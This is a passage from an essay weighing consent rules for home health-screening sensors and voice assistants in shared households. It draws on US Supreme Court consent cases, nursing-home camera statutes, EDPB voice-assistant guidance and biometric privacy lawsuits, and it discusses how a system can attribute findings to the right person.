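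But in each of Roberts's examples the other person can already see the thing, and the only dispute is over who else may see it. Ana can hear Ben snore, but his apnoea score would not exist unless she bought a device to produce it. Ben also can't keep his breathing private the way he could keep his belongings private, by locking them in a suitcase.

Roberts also thought that the majority had drawn an arbitrary line, because its rule protects an occupant who comes to the door but not one who is asleep in the next room. Souter admitted that the line was a fine one but defended it as simple to apply. The majority depended on the vote of Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote that if he had to choose between a rule that one occupant's consent always suffices and a rule that it never does, he would choose the first. He joined the ruling because the objector was present and the police were only looking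 for evidence and could easily have sought a warrant.

Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the veto in *Fernandez v. California* (2014), upholding a search by six votes to three because an objection counts only while the objector is there. Los Angeles police chasing a robbery suspect had heard screams from an apartment, and Roxanne Rojas answered the door with a fresh injury and blood on her shirt. Walter Fernandez came up behind her and told the officers they had no right to come in. They arrested him on suspicion of assaulting her. About an hour later an officer went back and got Rojas's consent to a search, which turned up ammunition and a sawn-off shotgun.

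Justice Samuel Alito gave two reasons. First, visitors are much more willing to accept an invitation when the person who objects has gone. Second, a standing objection would raise questions that courts could not answer neatly, such as how long it lasts, whether someone could make it in advance by putting up a sign, and which officers it would bind. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Fernandez had objected plainly and that the officers could hardly have forgotten within the hour. She quoted an appeals court judge's remark that it is only "in a Hobbesian world" that people owe each other no more than what the other person is present to enforce.

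Scalia also doubted that property law supported Souter's position, which had partly relied on it. The few authorities he found mostly suggested that a guest invited by one joint tenant does not trespass, even if the other tenant has forbidden the visit.

### From a police search to an always-on assistant

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so none of these rulings stops Ana from switching on a sensor. They are useful as arguments about what people who share a home owe each other. Some of those arguments apply better to an assistant than others.

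The rule about presence suits home screening badly. A police search is a single event, and Ben can stand in the doorway to object. An assistant works all night, and an apnoea detector works only on someone who is asleep, so a veto that lapsed whenever Ben fell asleep would be no use to him.

Most of Alito's practical worries also disappear. The assistant could store Ben's refusal as a setting and apply it every night until he changed it or moved out. If a standing objection is fair in principle, as Ginsburg thought, it is easier to honour in a home, where only one system has to follow it, than in a city with thousands of police officers working different shifts.

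Other differences count against the veto. Police who are refused can take what they know to a magistrate, who may overrule the objector. Ana has nobody to appeal to, so Ben's refusal is more final than Scott Randolph's was. The person who refuses also usually has less at stake, since Ana cannot send anyone to prison. And if the device does all its analysis inside the home, no outsider is involved, so Ben can object only to what Ana would learn.

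*Randolph* also gives this view less support than its proponents claim. Souter said that the police need not look for occupants who might object. His rule allows a search until someone objects, and doesn't require every occupant to agree. Nobody has asked Ana's mother about the screening, so it could go ahead under Souter's rule but not under one that requires every adult's agreement. The stricter rule seems right for sensors, because people notice police officers at the door but can easily miss a radar unit on the ceiling.

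### Cameras in shared nursing home rooms

Several American states have written the stricter version into law for shared nursing home rooms. Families put cameras in these rooms to catch staff who abuse or neglect a relative, and the camera often films a roommate too. Berridge, Halpern and Levy counted seven state laws on such cameras in *Cameras on beds* (2019). By February 2025 there were 19, according to a Florida House of Representatives committee staff analysis, *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025). In Florida, 84% of licensed nursing home beds are in shared rooms.

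Minnesota's statute, Minnesota Legislature's *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, works like this:

1. The resident who wants a camera signs a consent form. If a medical professional decides that the resident cannot understand what monitoring involves, a representative may sign, but only after explaining the device and asking the resident. If the resident objects, the representative cannot consent.
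2. The resident then gets written consent from anyone who shares the room, under the same rules.
3. If the roommate refuses, the facility must make a reasonable attempt to accommodate the resident who wants the camera. Offering that resident a move to another available shared room is enough.
4. A resident who chooses a private room instead pays the private rate, and the facility need not provide one to somebody who can't afford it. If it has no space, it must look at the request again every two weeks.
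5. Either person may withdraw consent at any time. If the roommate withdraws and the camera stays on, the facility must remove it.
6. Before a new roommate moves in, the resident must remove or disable the camera unless the newcomer has already agreed in writing.

A roommate can also consent with conditions. The form must list some standard conditions, such as no sound recording, or switching the camera off during bathing, medical examinations or a visit from an intimate partner. The facility may not retaliate against anyone for agreeing or refusing. Visitors are notified by a sign at the entrance, but their consent is not required.

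The resident who wants monitoring buys the camera, pays to install it and, if a roommate refuses, moves. This seems fair to a roommate who asked for none of it. But the facility has done its duty once it offers a bed in another shared room, where the next roommate can also refuse, so a frightened resident who cannot pay for a private room may never get a camera.

Minnesota makes one exception for urgent cases. A resident who reasonably fears retaliation by the facility can run a camera for up to 14 days without telling the facility, by sending the form to the state's long-term care ombudsman, an independent advocate for residents. The roommate must still consent, presumably because the roommate is not the person under suspicion.

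Rhode Island adopted a similar law, *Electronic Monitoring in Nursing and Assisted Living Facilities* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2024), which took effect on 30 January 2025, according to Hall Render's *Rhode Island Law Update* (2025). Monitoring cannot begin until any roommate has completed the form. The provision on *Refusal of roommate to consent* follows Minnesota's almost word for word. The American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island opposed a version of the bill in its *Testimony on 24-H 7969* (2024), partly because of concerns about roommates' privacy.

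Florida considered giving roommates more control over the details of monitoring. Under the Florida House of Representatives' bill *An act relating to electronic monitoring devices in long-term care facilities* (2025), a roommate could have required the camera to point away from them or ruled out particular devices, and could have changed these conditions at any time by filing a new form. According to the staff analysis of an earlier draft, if a roommate refused consent, the facility would move "one of the residents". Under the later text, the facility would move the resident who wanted the camera, and only with that resident's consent.

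The bill died in committee in June 2025, according to Florida Senate's *CS/HB 223* (2025). A successor that also required roommates' consent died in March 2026, according to Florida Senate's *HB 651* (2025). According to the staff analysis, some Florida facilities forbid cameras in the absence of a law, and many families have hidden them. Any veto carries the risk that people will hide devices. If Ben's refusal leaves Ana with no permitted way to protect her mother, she may hide the sensor from him.

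These laws show that a rule requiring everyone's agreement can be written into law, with forms, deadlines and someone to enforce it. But they fit Ana's home less well than they first appear to. Nursing home roommates are usually strangers, and the facility can separate them with little disruption to either, whereas Ana and Ben share a bed because they want to. Their home also has no manager to find Ana another room or remove her sensor if Ben withdraws his consent. The laws, such as Minnesota's, cover devices that capture audio or video, so a mattress pad that records neither would probably fall outside them even in a nursing home.

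### How a research project asked whole households

SPHERE, a University of Bristol project to develop ways of monitoring health at home, required the whole household to agree to take part. It installed environmental sensors and cameras in ordinary homes and gave people wearable devices. Fifty households with 95 people took part, some for months or years. The cameras recorded only silhouettes, and an app let people pause the recording or delete data.

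For *“A Question of Trust” and “a Leap of Faith”*, Kennedy, Huxtable and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people from 7 of these households, ranging from children under five to a man in his eighties. The researchers asked about disagreements, and no household reported one over the decision to join. Everyone was satisfied with the consent process, though several people had forgotten much of what they had agreed to. One woman said it was like consenting "in theory" to something you don't quite understand.

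The lack of disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A refusal from someone like Ben would have kept his household out of the project. The people interviewed had also volunteered separately for the sensors and the interviews, and five of the seven households had links to the university. Several interviewees said they would have felt differently about a commercial company, the kind of organization that provides most home assistants.

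Refusing also did little harm. Participants expected no direct benefit from SPHERE, so keeping a household out didn't deprive a relative of protection. The researchers could also recruit another family instead, an option Ana doesn't have.

One teenage girl told the interviewer that she had "kind of, went along" because everyone else was taking part. She sounded interested rather than bullied. But Kennedy and colleagues saw a risk in household research that some members merely go along with the others, and acknowledged that interviewing families together may have kept children or less confident adults from speaking up. Some households also said that visitors were uncomfortable with the equipment, so even a household's unanimous agreement does not cover everyone within range.

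### Refusing protection on someone else's behalf

If every adult must agree, one person's refusal can leave another without help. Suppose Ben vetoes a fall detector to protect his privacy, and Ana's mother then falls and lies on the kitchen floor for four hours. The case is worse if the person who refuses is the source of the danger. A man who hits his partner has a strong motive to object to a device that recognises screaming, and the rule lets him block it.

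Roberts raised the same problem in his *Randolph* dissent. He wrote that requests for police help often come from people who live with an abuser, and that the majority had given the abuser a veto over those requests. He asked what would happen, once the door closed again, to the person who had invited the police in.

Souter replied that entering a home to protect someone is different from searching it for evidence. Police who have good reason to believe that violence has just occurred or is about to may enter even if the other occupant objects. The partner who wants help can also tell the police what she knows or bring them evidence herself. Breyer went further and suggested that an abuse victim's invitation would itself be a special reason for the police to enter at once.

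This reply is persuasive about police officers but only partly applies to sensors. The police usually have a reason to enter because somebody has called them, whereas a fall detector has to monitor the kitchen every day to detect a single fall. An exception for known emergencies therefore lets people rescue Ana's mother only after they learn that she is on the floor, and the detector was meant to alert them to that.

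A supporter of the veto could propose less intrusive protection. Ana's mother could wear an alarm button, which senses nobody else, and an abused partner could carry a phone. These help some people, but someone with memory loss may forget to press the button, and an abuser can take the phone. An absolute veto is very hard to defend when a person faces serious danger and no device would protect them without also monitoring Ben.

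The objection has much less force against Ben's refusal of the apnoea pad, because he is the person the pad would protect. Adults are generally free to decline a medical test even when their partners think they are being foolish, and Ben's untreated apnoea would harm Ana mainly by worrying her and keeping her awake. If he drove a bus for a living, it could also endanger other people. The case for a veto is therefore stronger when the findings would be about the person who uses it than when the screening would protect somebody else.

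Some abusers may also want more sensing. A controlling partner who holds the account may want to know who came to the house and when the other person slept. If the account holder decides alone, that partner gets the sensors. The veto at least gives the other partner a formal right to refuse them, though she may be afraid to use it.

### Agreement under pressure

Requiring every adult's consent protects people only if they can refuse, and someone may not dare to refuse a partner who controls the money or loses his temper. In a footnote, Souter accepted that a battered person may be afraid to say openly that she is frightened, but he thought such a person was also unlikely to invite the police in to search.

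*Fernandez* shows that a signature can be weak evidence of free consent, although there the pressure allegedly came from the police. Alito wrote that denying Rojas the right to let officers into her own home would show disrespect for her independence. According to Ginsburg's dissent, Rojas testified that an officer had told her the investigation would determine whether they took her children away, and that she signed after 20 or 30 minutes because she wanted it to end. The trial judge believed only some of her testimony. He found no coercion but agreed that she "may have felt pressured", and her consent stood.

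A judge rarely examines afterwards whether one partner pressured the other, and much of the pressure is too ordinary for anyone to call it coercion. Ana might raise the subject at dinner every night for a month until Ben gives in. He would then have agreed in some sense, but mainly so that she would stop bringing it up.

A recorded yes can harm the victim later, even if it was worthless as consent. This weakens the defence that asking her leaves her no worse off than a rule under which nobody asks. In *Garner v. Amazon*, a woman's knowledge of the recordings counted against her from the day she sued, and a signed form would be stronger evidence. Having said yes could also make a victim feel that she has lost the right to complain.

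It would help if the vendor asked each adult separately, on their own phone, and let any of them withdraw without sending the account holder an alert that names them. But with only two or three adults in the home, Ana would quickly work out who had switched the screening off. Minnesota's ban on retaliation has no equivalent between partners, and a vendor probably couldn't supply one. Easy withdrawal would still be of some help to a person who is pressured only occasionally.

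### Screening by room or by hour

Ana and Ben may not need to settle who prevails. Ben mainly objects to findings about his sleep, while Ana mainly worries about her mother falling, and these concerns overlap less than it has seemed so far.

Screening by room would put a radar unit in the mother's bedroom, if she agrees, and nothing in the couple's. Roberts's distinction between common areas and private rooms supports this approach, as does the Florida bill's option of turning a camera away from the roommate. But people also fall in kitchens and hallways. The approach also works less well with equipment such as Wi-Fi sensing, which can pick up movement on the other side of a wall.

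In the shared rooms, the system could run only while Ana and Ben are both out, which is when Ana's mother most needs it, and stop when Ben comes home. Minnesota's conditions for bathing and partners' visits use the same idea. Ben would have to be able to check that the sensors are off, so he would need his own switch or a device with a visible shutter. This arrangement would not help the nanny and the cleaner, who would be at home with Ana's mother during those hours.

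Ana could also limit the apnoea pad to herself. By Minnesota's logic, she should take it to another bed because she is the one who wants monitoring. That would be sad for a couple, and she would learn nothing about Ben's sleep, which was her reason for wanting the pad on his side. Ben would not accept having his sleep screened in any room or at any hour. If she still thinks he has apnoea, she can describe the pauses she hears and ask him to see a doctor.

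## The view that each person can agree only to findings about themselves

Some people would make it a rule for the whole home that a person's agreement covers only findings about that person. On this view, Ana may have the apnoea pad analyse her breathing because she agreed to it, but the system must make no findings about Ben because he refused. Neither can veto the other's screening, and it doesn't matter who holds the account.

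This view fits the usual understanding of consent better than letting the account holder decide or giving every adult a veto, because each person gives up or keeps only their own claim.

The view also avoids the worst result of a veto, because Ben cannot stop Ana's mother from having a fall detector in the kitchen, as long as it reports only her falls. The detector will still sense him, since the view limits what a system may conclude about people, not whom its sensors pick up. That suits Ben, who mainly objects to findings, but it would not help someone who can't relax in a room with a camera, whatever the software does with the pictures.

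Taken strictly, the view has the awkward implication that if Ben has not agreed to findings about himself, the detector should report nothing when he collapses in the kitchen. But he can agree to findings about falls and refuse findings about his sleep, as many people in his position probably would.

### European guidance on voice assistants

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) come close to adopting this view, at least for companies.

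The guidelines distinguish three kinds of user. Registered users have bought the device or set up an account on it. Non-registered users knowingly talk to a device that belongs to someone else. Accidental users, who may or may not have an account, make a request without realising it, for example by saying something that sounds like the device's wake word. Ana is a registered user. Her mother is a non-registered user when she asks the kitchen speaker for the date, and the weekend guest could easily become an accidental one.

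A European directive on electronic communications generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it. It exempts what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. This exemption covers answering the mother's question but not building a profile of her. The EDPB concludes that companies need to attribute consent to specific users and should process non-registered users' data only to carry out their requests. Ana's acceptance of the terms therefore doesn't let the company do more with her mother's question than answer it. The EDPB also thinks an accidental activation is very unlikely to count as valid consent. A company that discovers one should delete the recording unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

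The GDPR is stricter about certain sensitive data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies. This includes health data, and biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour) used to identify a particular person. One exception is explicit consent from the person the data is about. The EDPB considers this the only exception that fits recognising people by their voices.

Companies should also ask for consent to each purpose separately. Someone could then let a smart speaker recognise their voice so that it can open their calendar, but refuse to have their speech analysed for signs of memory loss.

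The guidelines mention patented methods for inferring health from a voice, and they advise companies against analysing voices for signs of "possible disease". This advice is part of a general duty to collect no more data than the service needs, so Ana could argue that screening is the service she wants. But that argument covers only her own voice, because nobody else in the home has requested screening.

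The EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts, and they don't govern Ana herself while she stays within the GDPR's household exemption. They cover voice assistants, not mattress pads or radar, although the GDPR's rule on health data applies to a company whatever sensor it uses. The EDPB also concedes that companies may find it especially hard to meet its demand that they inform every user, including accidental ones, by the time they process that user's data.

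### How a system decides whose signal it has

Under this view, a screening system must be able to tell whom each finding is about. If Ana agrees and Ben refuses, a system that can't tell them apart can't follow both choices.

Most methods begin with enrolment. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, people who enrol in Alexa's Voice ID read several phrases aloud in the app. Software turns such recordings into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that summarises how the person sounds. When somebody speaks later, the software computes a new voiceprint, compares it with the stored ones and accepts the closest match if it meets a threshold the company chooses. With a strict threshold, the system will sometimes fail to recognise Ana, and with a loose one it will sometimes mistake Ben for Ana.

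Face recognition does much the same with measurements of the face. Home cameras often film people from behind, so Google's Nest cameras also use clues such as body size and clothing colour, as the law firm Baird Holm notes in *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026). Clothing is presumably a less reliable clue when people in a home share clothes.

Gait recognition uses the outline of a moving body and the rhythm of its steps. Radar and Wi-Fi sensing can pick up similar information from reflected signals. A radar unit can also track several people separately without recognising any of them. A mattress pad may identify people only by their position and record anyone lying on Ana's side as Ana.

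Laboratory error rates for these methods can be very low. For voices, *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on a standard collection of celebrity interviews. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the software wrongly rejected just under 1% of genuine matches and wrongly accepted the same percentage of false ones. The Wi-Fi recognition in *BFId* was similarly accurate.

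The accuracy of gait recognition can fall sharply in less controlled conditions. *OpenGait* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that picked the right person about 98% of the time when people walked normally in a laboratory. Its accuracy fell to about 77% when they wore coats, and to about 65% on footage from a supermarket. Newer models do better, but a vendor's laboratory figure may still overstate accuracy in everyday use.

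None of these tests took place in a family's home, so they give no error rate for Ana and Ben. A home is easier in one way, because the system chooses among a handful of people instead of hundreds, but people also talk from the next room with the television on, and relatives can sound and move alike, which makes identification harder. The EDPB says that voice identification should be accurate enough to link data reliably to the right person, and about equally accurate for different demographic groups, but it gives no number. The second requirement matters because face recognition has made more errors with some groups, most prominently dark-skinned women, as the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out in its *Legal Case Against Ring’s Face Recognition Feature* (2025).

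A health screening system may be least reliable at attributing a finding to the right person when the finding would be most useful, because illness can change the traits that the system uses to recognise people. A stroke can slur someone's speech, and Parkinson's disease alters the way people walk. A system that recognises people by their gait cannot identify someone lying on the kitchen floor.

### When Ben's nights enter Ana's record

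Suppose Ana and Ben each sleep at home 300 nights a year, and the system assigns each person's nights correctly 97% of the time (an assumed figure). About nine of Ben's nights (3% of 300) would then enter Ana's record, and about nine of hers would be missing from it.

Those nine nights would hardly affect Ana's average. If her breathing pauses 3 times an hour and Ben's 30 times, her yearly average rises from 3 to about 3.8, still below 5, the usual cut-off for mild apnoea. But the nine nights would stand out on a nightly chart, and Ana could easily guess whose breathing they recorded. So even a fairly accurate system would give her a finding about Ben that he had refused to let anyone make.

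If the app showed her only a long-term average, this leak would largely disappear, as long as comparing one week's average with the next didn't reveal the same information. The system could also discard nights when the sleeper's identity is uncertain. Suppose it keeps the 240 most certain nights per person and identifies the sleeper correctly on 99.5% of them. Only about one of Ben's nights would then reach Ana's record. She would lose 60 of her own nights, but that matters little for apnoea, which shows up over many nights.

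Discarding uncertain signals is much riskier when the system is detecting falls. If there is only an 80% chance that the person on the floor is Ana's mother, ignoring the signal could leave her there for hours. The strict version of this view doesn't allow the system to send an alert that has a one in five chance of concerning somebody else, such as Ben, but sending it would be better.

Companies may also prefer to accept too much data rather than too little. The EDPB describes this preference in wake word detection, where developers often set a low threshold on the device so that it nearly always responds to its user, then run a stricter check on the server. An owner quickly notices when her assistant fails to respond, but she is less likely to notice that it has taken in a little of someone else's data, and Ben may never find out.

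### Recognising Ben in order to leave him out

Even a system that attributes every finding to the right person may have to recognise Ben in order to ignore him. The EDPB says that when a registered user sets up voice identification, the assistant also processes the voices of non-registered and accidental users to identify them. It may record their voice models to tell them apart from the registered user. Ana's consent to voice identification could therefore subject Ben to biometric processing that requires his own explicit consent.

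Several American lawsuits over cameras raise the same problem. One is *Sigwalt v. Amazon*, the proposed class action over Ring's Familiar Faces feature. The complaint argues that the feature has to scan every face in view before it can tell whether the face is familiar, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. Ring stores the profiles in the cloud and says it removes unnamed profiles after 30 days without recognition and all profiles after 180. The complaint also alleges that the system keeps a library of unfamiliar faces and gives passers-by no way to opt out, according to *Ring Lawsuit Claims ‘Familiar Faces’ Feature Violates ‘Basic Notions’ of Consumer Privacy*.

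Google faces similar claims about its Nest cameras. Virginia residents filed *Fennessy v. Google* on 29 June 2026, as Varona (2026) reported in *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. *Trevino v. Google* followed two days later and *Miller v. Google* on 17 July. In September a judge combined the three as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The Miller complaint alleges that the camera compares every face with the owner's library and stores the image whether or not it finds a match, according to Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*. It also alleges that the system cannot exclude children. Google asked the court on 1 December to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs "have no obvious claim for their alleged harms", as Konnath (2026) reported in *Google Says Nest Cam Face Detection Action Must Be Tossed*.

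These are only allegations, but it is hard to dispute that a camera must examine a face to determine that it isn't Ana's. Whether the company must also keep the result and send it to a server depends on how it designs the product.

Illinois has the best-known American law on this, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Before a company collects a faceprint or voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Neither Ring nor Google offers its familiar-face feature in Illinois, and Ring also withholds its feature in Texas and in Portland, Oregon.

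The plaintiffs treat this as a sign that the companies know they need consent. A company might withhold a feature merely to avoid lawsuits, but it would have less to fear if it could easily get a release from everyone its cameras see. EFF considers getting those releases impossible, particularly from people who don't own the cameras. It also notes that Google paid $1.375 billion to settle a Texas lawsuit that alleged, among other things, that Nest cameras captured the face geometry of non-users. Outside Illinois and Texas, Colorado requires companies that decide why and how to process biometric data to get consent, and Maryland, in EFF's reading, essentially forbids such companies to collect it from bystanders.

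Getting a release is more realistic inside a home than on a pavement, because Ana knows who lives with her and the vendor could send Ben a form. But Ben would refuse to sign it, and the vendor would then need a way to screen Ana without making a template of him.

The large class action over Alexa's Voice ID offers limited guidance on people like Ben because it concerns enrolment. The plaintiffs first proposed a separate group of bystanders, people without Alexa accounts who had spoken near a device (Ro, 2020, *Class Action Lawsuits Allege Privacy Violations by Smart Speakers*). The class that the court certified in November 2025 covers everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint since June 2014 (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*). That wording could include a bystander whose voiceprint Amazon had made without enrolment. But the named plaintiffs had all enrolled,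 and Amazon put the number of enrolled users with Illinois billing addresses at about 1.18 million.

They complain that Amazon asked permission to create a "Voice ID" without telling them it was a voiceprint. The case is therefore about how well informed the consenting person is, which matters for Ana because this view relies on her consent. Amazon denies the claims. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear its challenge to the certification, and the parties scheduled a second mediation for 29 October.

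### Whether an unnamed template identifies anyone

A vendor could reply that its system never identifies Ben, because it labels him only as an unknown person. Courts have disagreed about this argument. In *Wise v. Ring* (2022), Ring argued that a face template is protected only if the company also holds something like the person's name or telephone number. The judge let the case continue, finding it plausible that Ring could identify at least some of the people its cameras captured, according to Biometric Update.

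The district court in *G.T. v. Samsung* was more sympathetic to the company and dismissed a case about a phone app that sorts photographs by face. It did so partly because the plaintiffs alleged only that the app grouped unidentified faces together and left the phone's owner to add the names, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants*. A federal judge in California let an Illinois woman's voiceprint claims against Meta proceed because the parties still disputed whether her recordings could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

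Leaving out the name makes almost no difference in Ana's bedroom, because if "unknown adult 1" sleeps next to her every night, she knows who it is. An unnamed template protects a stranger in a crowd far better than it protects someone in a home with three adults.

The appeals court in the Samsung case instead relied on a point that matters more for home assistants. A company does not possess or collect biometric data merely by supplying software that processes it on the user's own device, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026). The company must have some control over the data, according to a Washington Legal Foundation analysis (2026). If an assistant kept all its templates on a hub in Ana's kitchen, beyond the vendor's control, the vendor might owe Ben nothing under the Illinois law. The statute's definition of a private entity includes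 individuals, so in theory Ana herself might need a written release from Ben, although the well-known suits target companies.

A local hub would keep Ben's face off a company's server, but it could still tell Ana just as much.

A momentary comparison does not seem to wrong Ben, though a strict supporter of this view might say it does. Ana recognises his cough through a wall without asking him first, and a device that determines only that a signal isn't Ana's and then deletes it collects less information about him than she does. Ben has a much stronger complaint if the system stores a template of him, because it can then recognise him again the next day, and the vendor can later find other uses for the template.

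### Designs that avoid keeping a template of him

A system could match only the people who have enrolled and discard everyone else on the device. For Ana's screening it would work like this:

1. The sensor holds a short stretch of signal in temporary memory.
2. Software on the device compares the signal with Ana's template.
3. If it doesn't match, the device deletes it without analysing it for anything else.
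4. If it matches, the device looks for signs of illness and adds the result to Ana's record.

The order matters because a device that scores the breathing before working out whose it is has already made a finding about Ben, even if it then discards it. Voice assistants already use a similar arrangement to detect their wake words. The EDPB explains that the device keeps a few seconds of sound and sends nothing out until it detects the word. The EDPB also recommends that companies generate, store and match voice models only on the local device. This is harder with breathing because the system may need several minutes of it, and may have to study the breathing pattern itself, to work out who is in the bed.

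Ben also has to trust that the device deletes his data, since he can't see it happen. A vendor could let an independent laboratory check the software, but a later update might undo what the laboratory approved.

Another option is to recognise people only when they ask. The EDPB prefers this to analysing every voice the assistant hears. A user could say "identification", or the assistant could ask whether they want to be identified and wait for a yes. That works well for opening a bank account, the EDPB's example. It doesn't suit fall detection, because people can't predict when they will fall. It could work for sleep if Ana pressed a button at bedtime, but the pad would still need to detect when Ben had rolled over to her side.

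The consenting person could also wear a tag, such as a wristband that sends out a short-range radio signal. The system would follow whichever moving target carried the tag and ignore the rest, so it would need no template of anyone's face or voice. The EDPB mentions physical tokens as a way to prove identity, and notes that companies would have to create, distribute and manage them. In Ana's home, the more likely problem is that her mother leaves the tag on the bathroom shelf. The system would also have to locate the tag precisely. In a double bed, an error of half a metre would be enough to record Ben's breathing as Ana's.

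If Ana is going to wear a device anyway, it could also do the measuring. Some smartwatches already check for signs of sleep apnoea. Because a watch measures the person wearing it, it avoids nearly all the problems of attribution and, for Ana's own sleep, fits this view better than any sensor in the room. It wouldn't tell her what she wants to know about Ben, but this view doesn't entitle her to that information.

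Finally, Ben could enrol solely so that the system can recognise him and delete his data. Since consent to one purpose doesn't extend to others, he could allow this and still refuse all health findings. Ring has a similar feature, but its purpose is to spare the owner needless alerts. Once the camera recognises a person, the owner can tell it to ignore them, according to Boston 25 News' *Is Ring’s facial recognition a big help or Big Brother?*. The camera presumably has to go on recognising the person to suppress those alerts.

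A general rule that people must enroll to be ignored conflicts with this view, though Ben might accept enrolling if he trusted the vendor. The cleaner would have to hand over her faceprint to avoid screening she never agreed to, and a guest who did nothing would be screened. If a finding about someone requires that person's own agreement, the system should leave out everyone who hasn't agreed, without asking them to do anything.

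### Working out the answer by elimination

A system can also reveal a finding about a person without naming them. In a home with only two adults, Ana and Ben, the system might report that one of them shows signs of illness and tell Ana, who agreed to screening, that her own results are clear. Ana would then know that Ben is the one who may be ill.

An average can also reveal Ben's result. Suppose Ana and Ben slept the same number of hours, and the app shows an average of 20 pauses an hour for the bedroom. If Ana's own figure is 4, Ben's must be 36, because the average of 4 and 36 is 20. Neither the average nor Ana's figure alone is a finding about Ben, but anyone who has both can easily work one out.

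To hide a bad result from Ana, the app would have to withhold the bedroom result every night, whatever it was. If it usually shows "no concerns" and one morning shows "result withheld", she will infer that the result was bad.

The difficulty grows as more people agree. Suppose the system reports that one member of the household has a problem, and everyone but Ben has agreed to see their own results. If the others share their results and find they are all clear, they will know the problem is Ben's despite his refusal. His privacy then depends on other people's choices, which this view was meant to prevent.

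Statistical offices often suppress counts for very small groups, or add random noise to published figures, so that nobody can work out one person's answers. In a home every group is very small, and noise large enough to hide one of two people would usually make the figure useless to the other.

The safest rule is for the system to report only on named people who have agreed, and never on a room or household that includes someone who hasn't. Ana would see her own apnoea score but no figure for the bedroom. This rules out some useful products. A microphone that counts coughs in the living room, without identifying who coughed, could run only if everybody who might be there had agreed. For such products, this view amounts to the veto, extended to the guest and the cleaner.

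No rule can stop Ana from using what she already knows to work out whom an anonymous alert concerns. If the radar detects someone pacing the hallway at three in the morning and she was the only other person at home, she knows that it was Ben. A system could reduce this problem by sending such alerts only when they concern a person who has agreed, but it would then again have to identify whom each finding concerns, and it would sometimes be wrong.

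### Findings about two people at once

In the cases so far, each finding is about one person, and the difficulty is keeping it private to that person. Other findings are about two people from the start, and the rule that each person decides for themselves gives no clear answer when one agrees and the other refuses.

Infection is the easiest case. Suppose Ana agrees to screening and the system detects from her cough and fever that she probably has flu. Ben shares her bed, so he has probably been exposed. That is information about him, but it seems absurd that Ana would have needed his permission. People routinely learn their own diagnoses without asking their partners, and if they needed permission, nobody who lived with someone who refused could find out that they were infectious.

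One reasonable limit is for the system to report only what it finds in Ana. She may draw her own conclusions about Ben, but if the software records him as a likely case, or reports him to the vendor as one, it has made a finding about him. This may be nearly the same information that Ana inferred privately, but the vendor can keep it on file.

Inherited conditions are harder because a relative may have good reason not to want to know. Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that affects movement and thinking, and each child of someone with the faulty gene has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Suppose a system analysed how Ana's mother walks and detected possible Huntington's, and a genetic test confirmed it. Ana would learn that her own risk was 50% and her 15-year-old's was 25%. If the 15-year-old then tested positive for the gene, Ana would learn that she almost certainly had it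 too, even if she had refused a test herself.

Home sensors can't read genes, so at most they start such a chain, but they might start it for people who wanted only a fall alarm. Ana's mother still has a strong claim to know about her own illness, and it would be cruel to keep it from her because Ana would rather not know. Controlling who gets the alert would probably protect Ana better. Her mother could see the result with a doctor and decide what to tell the family. If the result goes straight to Ana's phone because Ana holds the account, her mother can't decide whether to tell her, and Ana can't choose not to know.

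This view helps least in cases of violence. Suppose Ben hit Ana and the system recognised it. The finding "Ben hit Ana" is about both of them. If both must agree to it, Ben can block the record of what he did. If Ana's agreement is enough, the system makes a serious finding about Ben even though he refused.

Reporting only the part of a finding that concerns the person who consented doesn't work. Ana agreed to findings about herself, so the system could report only that somebody had hit her. But Ben was the only other adult in the room, so the report would still identify him. And if the software mistook a fall or a noisy film for an assault, Ben would be falsely accused because of a system he wanted no part in.

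A version of this problem arises under the EDPB's guidance, which allows each user, registered or not, to exercise their data rights "without prejudice to any other users' rights". If Ben asks the company to delete a recording of an argument and Ana wants to keep it as evidence, the guidance doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

If the finding is that Ben assaulted Ana, most people would side with Ana, and they would be right to. One could say that the finding belongs to her because it concerns what happened to her. But a finding that Ana and Ben had sex also concerns what happened to each of them, and there either partner's refusal seems enough to forbid it. The cases differ because Ben has no good claim to keep an assault secret from the person he assaulted or from those who could protect her, while he has a very good claim to keep his sex life out of a log. Counting who agreed doesn't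 reveal this difference, so one has to ask what the finding is for, how serious the danger is and who will see it.

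## The view that purpose and safeguards matter more than consent

Consent can't be what makes every sensor that runs day and night in a shared home acceptable. A smoke alarm is such a sensor, and hosts don't ask weekend guests to agree to it. If a guest objected and the host left it on, few people would think the host had wronged anyone.

On the fourth view, some screening is permissible even though somebody in the home has not agreed, because it meets a serious need and places little burden on the others. Other screening would be wrong even if everybody agreed to it, such as a camera in the bathroom, or software that scored the nanny's mood every hour and sent Ana the scores. Consent still matters on this view, but how much it matters depends on what the system looks for, who learns the result and what happens to the data afterwards.

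### What makes a smoke alarm acceptable

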